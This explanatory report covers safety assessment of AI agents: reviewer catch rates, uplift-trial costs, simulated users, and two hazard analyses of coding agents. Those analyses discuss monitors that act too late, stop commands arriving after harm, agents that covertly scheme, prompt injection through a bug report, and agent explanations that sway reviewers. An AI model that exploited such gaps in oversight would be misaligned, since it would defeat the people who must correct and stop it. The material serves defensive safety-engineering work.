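An improved display does not necessarily help reviewers catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from an agent that works in a web browser. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the existing display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the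 small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old. They also found errors faster with the new display, which is useful to a reviewer with sixty changes a day, but an assessor could not conclude from this study that it helps reviewers catch more of them.

A safety assessment should therefore credit human review only with the catch rate that has been measured, and only for the kinds of error tested. The payroll company could plant 100 known faults among its agent's ordinary changes and count how many its reviewers catch, which would give the rate to within about ten percentage points. If one change in ten contains a planted fault and each change takes ten minutes to review, the test requires 1,000 reviews, or about 170 hours. The reviewers would have done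 most of that work anyway.

How much human review an agent needs is also hard to predict from its unaided accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone could end up doing about a third more review than it needed.

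### What trials with people cost

The obstacle to these experiments can be time rather than money. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, about 22,600 hours in total in a staffed laboratory.

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual success rates were far lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

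A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 317 people per group. Both groups together would need 634 people and, at the same attendance, about 94,000 hours.

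After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal tests for a statistically significant difference do not make sense for uplift studies. It favors describing how AI changes what people do. Hong and colleagues' record of intermediate steps is a good example of what such description can add. But a developer whose safety threshold depends on the size of the uplift still needs an estimate of that size, with a range that does not understate the uncertainty.

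Results also arrive late. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared almost 16 months later, on 9 February 2026. By then, developers had released several generations of newer models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on such trials for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). The interviewees described related difficulties, including models that change, shifting baselines and users whose skills vary.

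Keeping a control group away from AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that search engines now include AI-generated text and that participants can use commercial chatbots at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in the laboratory, but four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

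The participants may also differ from the people an assessor is worried about. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, who worked alone on separate tasks with materials already in the building. A real attacker would face the added difficulty of finding a laboratory and supplies, but could study at night, recruit a trained colleague and keep trying for a year. A trial with novices therefore can't set an upper limit on what a determined group could do.

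### Simulated users as a substitute

Using a language model to play the user costs little and lets an assessor repeat a test as often as they like. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Simulated scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores, so an assessor could not have corrected them by subtracting a fixed amount.

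That was one simulator with one prompt, but broader comparisons have found similar differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously. Testing with such simulators could hide the failure found in the medical trial, in which people left out important facts.

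Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing only the simulator shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users matched real people least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test with simulated users could miss problems that mainly affect those groups.

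Simulation has worked better for comparing versions of a product. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes an earlier system, AgentA/B, in which simulated users detected usability improvements between versions of a web interface. Finding the better of two designs is easier than predicting how many customers will succeed, because an error that affects both versions equally cancels out.

An assessor can check a simulator by giving a small group of real users some of the same tasks and comparing the results, including how much they vary. The payroll company could use an AI model in place of its reviewer to test new versions of the review screen. Before relying on the model's catch rate, the company would have to give the same planted faults to the model and to its engineers and check whether the model misses the same ones the engineers do.

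## Two worked boundaries for coding agents

The trials with reviewers measured how well one safeguard works, but an assessor also has to decide which other people and safeguards to examine. Two analyses from 2026 consider that decision for coding agents, though neither involved running an agent. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around a whole AI developer that uses its own model to write code. Barrett and colleagues draw it around an agent configured by RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company, and the checks on that agent's work.

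### A boundary around the developer

Carlucci and colleagues describe a typical developer of advanced models, a composite based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on laws in California and the European Union. Its engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software, possibly including the programs that train and test later models. They analyze loss of control, which here means that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

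The analysts assumed that the company already has good safeguards and wanted to know what could still go wrong. In their scenario, the company protects the model's weights, monitors the agent automatically, runs at least some agents in sandboxes and has staff who investigate incidents. A person normally reviews the agent's code before anyone merges it into the shared codebase.

Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary at the edge of the organisation, in line with Leveson's rule of enclosing what the designers can control. Engineers, reviewers, monitoring staff and executives are inside, and society is outside. They explain that one event can cause different losses at the organisational and societal levels. If someone copies the company's secret technology, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of something dangerous. They feared that mixing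 the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

This choice excludes injury and death from their list of losses. The list covers six losses to the company, which are intellectual property, adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure or code. Harm to a stranger counts only if it also leads to a loss for the company, such as a fine. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the data taken would have counted only through OpenAI's legal or reputational losses. A regulator could use such an analysis to find weak oversight inside a company, but would also need one that starts from the public's losses.

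### Responsibilities without a named owner

The analysts applied three methods. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is meant for systems that exist only as a description of who will run them and how. AI developers publish no such description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety policies, system cards, risk reports and laws. For each control, they recorded who acts, what that person or program does, what the action affects and how the actor learns the result. Where the sources had no information on a question of governance, the analysts wrote "absent" instead of guessing.

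In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and labelled each one evidenced, violated or unknown. They think developers should disclose information about each requirement labelled unknown.

The finished model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. It revealed about 50 points on which the sources are incomplete or inconsistent. The sources cover monitoring and code review in some detail but say much less about who sets the policies. Four of the 21 actions have no named owner:

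- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires;
- pausing or restricting the model, or giving its work to a weaker trusted model or to people, if confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The sources also describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes without identifying who writes the rules these enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice when many small exceptions add up to much looser rules.

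Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in authority. An executive safety officer may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but the sources name nobody with a matching power to reduce use. Another entry in their own table narrows this finding, because it gives the same officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The sources still assign nobody the authority to pull back a model that is already in use. They also don't explain how the officer would learn whether an early release had gone badly.

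These gaps are in public documents. The analysts acknowledge that the company may well have assigned the tasks internally, but an outsider cannot verify that it has. The paper prints all 21 relationships but not the full list of about 50 items or the verdicts from the second pass, so readers cannot check the total.

### Correct commands that arrive too late

The second method is STPA, the four-step hazard analysis from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Analysts first define the boundary, losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for possible causes of each dangerous case.

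Carlucci and colleagues drew a diagram with three controllers: a software engineer, the company's safety and security team, and the agent, which acts on the codebase. They examined seven control actions and found 22 ways these actions could be unsafe. In the case they highlight, the safety team gives the right command and the stop mechanism works, but the command is useless because the agent has already produced harmful output.

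They give two possible causes for this. The team may see the problem immediately but have to wait for approval under the company's procedures, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team. Neither cause requires a broken component, and neither would show up in a test of the stop button.

According to public sources, a human reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. If the payroll agent made a change every two minutes (an invented rate), it could make 15 more changes in that time. The wait could be much longer for a task that runs all day, because Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that happens after a session ends. Carlucci and colleagues require the company to detect such a gap, then slow the agent down or hold back its output until its overseers can keep up.

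### Safeguards that weaken together

Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for problems that can arise in ordinary work. They divide the work into functions and record how the output of each affects the others. They then ask what could happen if several functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range. "Resonance" refers to small variations combining into a large effect.

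Carlucci and colleagues used six functions, including generating code, merging it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. Policy affects most of the others because it sets the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds. Over several months, busy staff might grant a few more exceptions, drop alerts that never seem to lead to anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the number of changes grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. In this way, checks that looked independent when the company introduced them could later miss the same errors.

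The agent reads the existing code in the codebase, including some it wrote itself, before it writes more. If it has a systematic bias, that bias can gradually enter the tests and examples that people use to judge its later work.

The analysts also worry about the explanation that comes with each change. A reviewer who reads it first may check whether the code does what the agent intended, but not whether the intention was sound. They think even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could make this mistake. Their remaining pattern is a sudden change of model, which is the hazard traced through both companies below.

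FRAM is designed for people who can watch the work. Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done, so their patterns are hypotheses. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers.

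### A boundary around RobotCorp's configured agent

Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent might do that. They created RobotCorp to try out a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a safety case well enough to act on it. The company's robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories, so faulty code could injure someone.

The draft safety case claims that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has a less than 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. RobotCorp's boundary is narrower than the developer's, yet its safety case counts injuries to customers' employees, which the developer's list of losses omits. An assessor therefore has to choose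 the losses separately from the boundary, because a wide boundary doesn't guarantee that harm to outsiders is included.

The core of the assessed system is a configuration of a model version, a scaffold and a set of permissions. The boundary also includes the checks on the agent's code, physical limits built into the robots, and monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems.

The team started with a simpler plan, in which RobotCorp would make Gemini 2.5 available for general use in the company and the team would rely on Google DeepMind's existing safety case. After finding objections to that case that they could not answer, they restricted the agent to product developers and widened the system to include the software development process, the way the organisation learns from experience, and the robots' surroundings. They also changed the decision so that the head of product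 development would decide only whether to pay for more safety work, and leave deployment for later.

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a safety case succeeds only because someone has narrowed the boundary. Reviewers should be just as suspicious of a widened one. RobotCorp's wider boundary lets the team count safeguards the company has not built yet, and the draft lists the evidence for its new code checks as "to be gathered". That may be enough for a funding decision, but it would not justify letting the agent's code into a robot.

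### Environment, exclusions and change

Barrett and colleagues want a system's description to state what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim still applies.

RobotCorp's environment contains things that the safety case relies on but does not assure. These include the base Gemini model as supplied, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law and the decision-maker. RobotCorp still has to examine how each of these connects to the agent. For example, its finance department is part of the environment, but RobotCorp has to show that the agent cannot use the finance systems to cause harm.

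The assurance process needs similar treatment because the agent writes tests and descriptions of its changes, which reviewers may use as evidence. RobotCorp gives this material no weight until a separate check has confirmed it. The company also bars the agent from working on the safety case itself, but Barrett and colleagues admit that this is currently only a policy, so the company might not detect a breach.

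Exclusions in this safety case come with numbers attached. The team divides the permitted probability of harm among three causes:

1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (the agent's mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming).

Scheming means the agent covertly and deliberately pursues an aim RobotCorp does not share. The team develops only this part and leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. Three quarters of the permitted risk therefore depends on work outside the document. If the misuse team could show only that its part of the risk is at most 1 in 5,000, the overall claim would fail even if the scheming argument were perfect.

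The allowance for scheming also has a gap. It has to cover both harm through the robots' code and harm that the agent causes directly in RobotCorp's systems, but the draft allows up to 1 in 40,000 for the code alone, which leaves nothing for direct harm. The draft does note that nobody has set the division yet. It doesn't explain where the overall target of 1 in 10,000 comes from.

Exclusions can also leave out harms that have more than one cause. If a stranger hid an instruction in a bug report and the agent followed it, the harm would probably fall under the misuse case. The team's rule assigns such harms to their dominant cause, but nobody has tested the rule on them. When the team compared its work with British government guidance on human insiders, it noticed that its draft did not consider an AI system that gives a malicious person access to RobotCorp's data. Barrett and colleagues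 write that, in a real project, this omission might mean the team had chosen the wrong risks to focus on.

Under RobotCorp's rule, if anyone alters the model version, the scaffold or the permissions, the agent can't merge code until the new configuration has passed its tests. It may still propose code changes in the meantime. This rule does not affect code in robots that customers have already bought. For those, RobotCorp would rely on audits, recalls and the robots' physical limits.

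One team member recorded a further weakness. The agent could become more capable as it builds up context and gets to know the code and its reviewers, even though its official configuration stays the same. Richard and colleagues described this problem for agents with memory, and RobotCorp's rule would not detect it.

### A new model version in each company

The table compares the two boundaries.

| | Typical AI developer | RobotCorp |
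|---|---|---|
| Relation to the model | Trains it and uses it internally | Buys access from a supplier |
| Inside the boundary | The agent, engineers, reviewers, safety staff, executives and internal policies | The configured agent, checks on its code, robots' physical limits, monitoring of other systems |
| Outside the boundary | Society | Base model as supplied, internet, corporate functions, law, decision-maker |
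| Harm that counts | Six kinds of loss to the company | Death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million |
| Excluded causes | Ordinary software faults and security failures, unless they contribute to loss of control | Human malice and the agent's mistakes, left to separate safety cases |
| What prompts another look | Proposed regular measurements of how well the controls are working | Any change to the model version, scaffold or permissions |

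Suppose a more capable model replaces the agent's current one, while the monitoring and review rules stay the same. The monitor may not detect the new model's mistakes, and reviewers may be used to checking simpler work.

Someone at the developer who applied Carlucci and colleagues' methods would find this hazard. One of the eight hazards in their STPA is safeguards that do not match the model's real capabilities. Their FRAM analysis shows how the mismatch can arise overnight, and in their STECA analysis the safety officer may allow the model's use before a full audit. Fixing the hazard is harder, because the seven control actions in the STPA diagram do not include choosing a model version or adjusting the monitor, and the public sources do not name anyone who maintains the alert rules. Executives would first have to give someone the job. That person could then delay the new model, restrict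 its tasks or have colleagues update the monitor, since everyone needed works for the same company.

At RobotCorp, the engineers who keep the configuration record would notice when Gemini 2.6 replaced 2.5. The agent would lose its merge rights, and the safety engineers would repeat the tests, including one that measures how many planted faults the checks catch. If the checks caught too few, RobotCorp could not retrain the model, but it could improve the checks, reduce the agent's permissions or stay with the old version for as long as the supplier offered it.

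RobotCorp can follow its rule only if it notices the change, which Yang's tests showed can be difficult. RobotCorp would therefore need to check the version recorded with every response, and preferably have a contract requiring the supplier to announce changes. Because the supplier is outside the boundary, its promise to announce changes is an assumption of use.

RobotCorp would handle a visible upgrade better than the developer would, because its rule stops the agent from merging code until someone has worked out who is responsible. It would do worse if its reviewers gradually became overloaded, since the configuration would be unchanged and nothing would prompt new tests, although the team listed reviewers' behaviour under pressure among the things it understood poorly. Under the developer's analysis, the company would check for this drift directly by comparing the number of changes with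 the time reviewers have. The payroll company buys its model and gives its reviewer sixty changes a day, so it needs both RobotCorp's rule and the developer's measurement.

### Different analysts and different lines

Both companies are invented, so neither team has shown that its hazards occur in practice. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because public documents contain too little information about how often problems happen and how much damage they do. A developer could check the findings against its own records, such as the time between an alert and a response, or the number and age of exceptions to its permission rules. Because some of these details could help an attacker, the analysts suggest that developers publish summaries and show the full data to an auditor in confidence.

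A team of four, with two people supporting them, produced Barrett and colleagues' example over 12 weeks. The draft lists 18 objections to its own argument, 17 of them unresolved. One objection the team rates as serious is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Carlucci and colleagues found the same problem with late stop commands.

The two analyses also agree that model upgrades are a hazard and that the agent's explanation could sway the reviewer. RobotCorp would hide the explanation during the first review, and test the idea by comparing how many faults reviewers catch with and without the explanation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected teams, because Barrett had already worked with Fillingham, one of Carlucci's co-authors, on *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a framework based on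 the same tradition of safety engineering.

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Mylius's earlier STPA of a coding agent concentrated on the loss of sensitive information, whereas Carlucci and colleagues gave equal attention to the loss of control over the company's code. Analysts in other fields also set different boundaries. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applies STPA to a form of radiotherapy, covered one hospital department and left out the wider hospital, equipment vendors and regulators. The analysts chose which scenarios to prioritise partly by what interested that department, and warn that others cannot adopt the results.

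Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, report an experiment on STPA and two other methods. They tested whether the same analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference. All three methods showed only weak to moderate stability and accuracy, with no statistically significant differences between them. Two separate teams might differ even more, but the experiment did not test this. In health care, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier work had found low reliability in some hazard analysis methods.

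A more structured procedure may help. Carlucci and colleagues used a newer method for finding causes, which STPA handbook co-author Thomas describes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*. Thomas lists better consistency and less dependence on the individual analyst among its advantages, but he developed the method himself.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model, which adds another source of variation. It wrote about 250 possible causes of unsafe control actions, and a separate instance grouped them into 35 types. The analysts reviewed the output but warn that using a model can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of tool and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, results attributed to different model versions, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Repeating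 a machine-assisted analysis therefore requires the prompts and model versions as well as the final table.

The payroll company could ask two people to draw the agent's boundary separately, each listing who controls what and how the person in control learns the result. If one includes the supplier's updates and the other leaves them out, the company needs to assign responsibility for those updates before testing begins.
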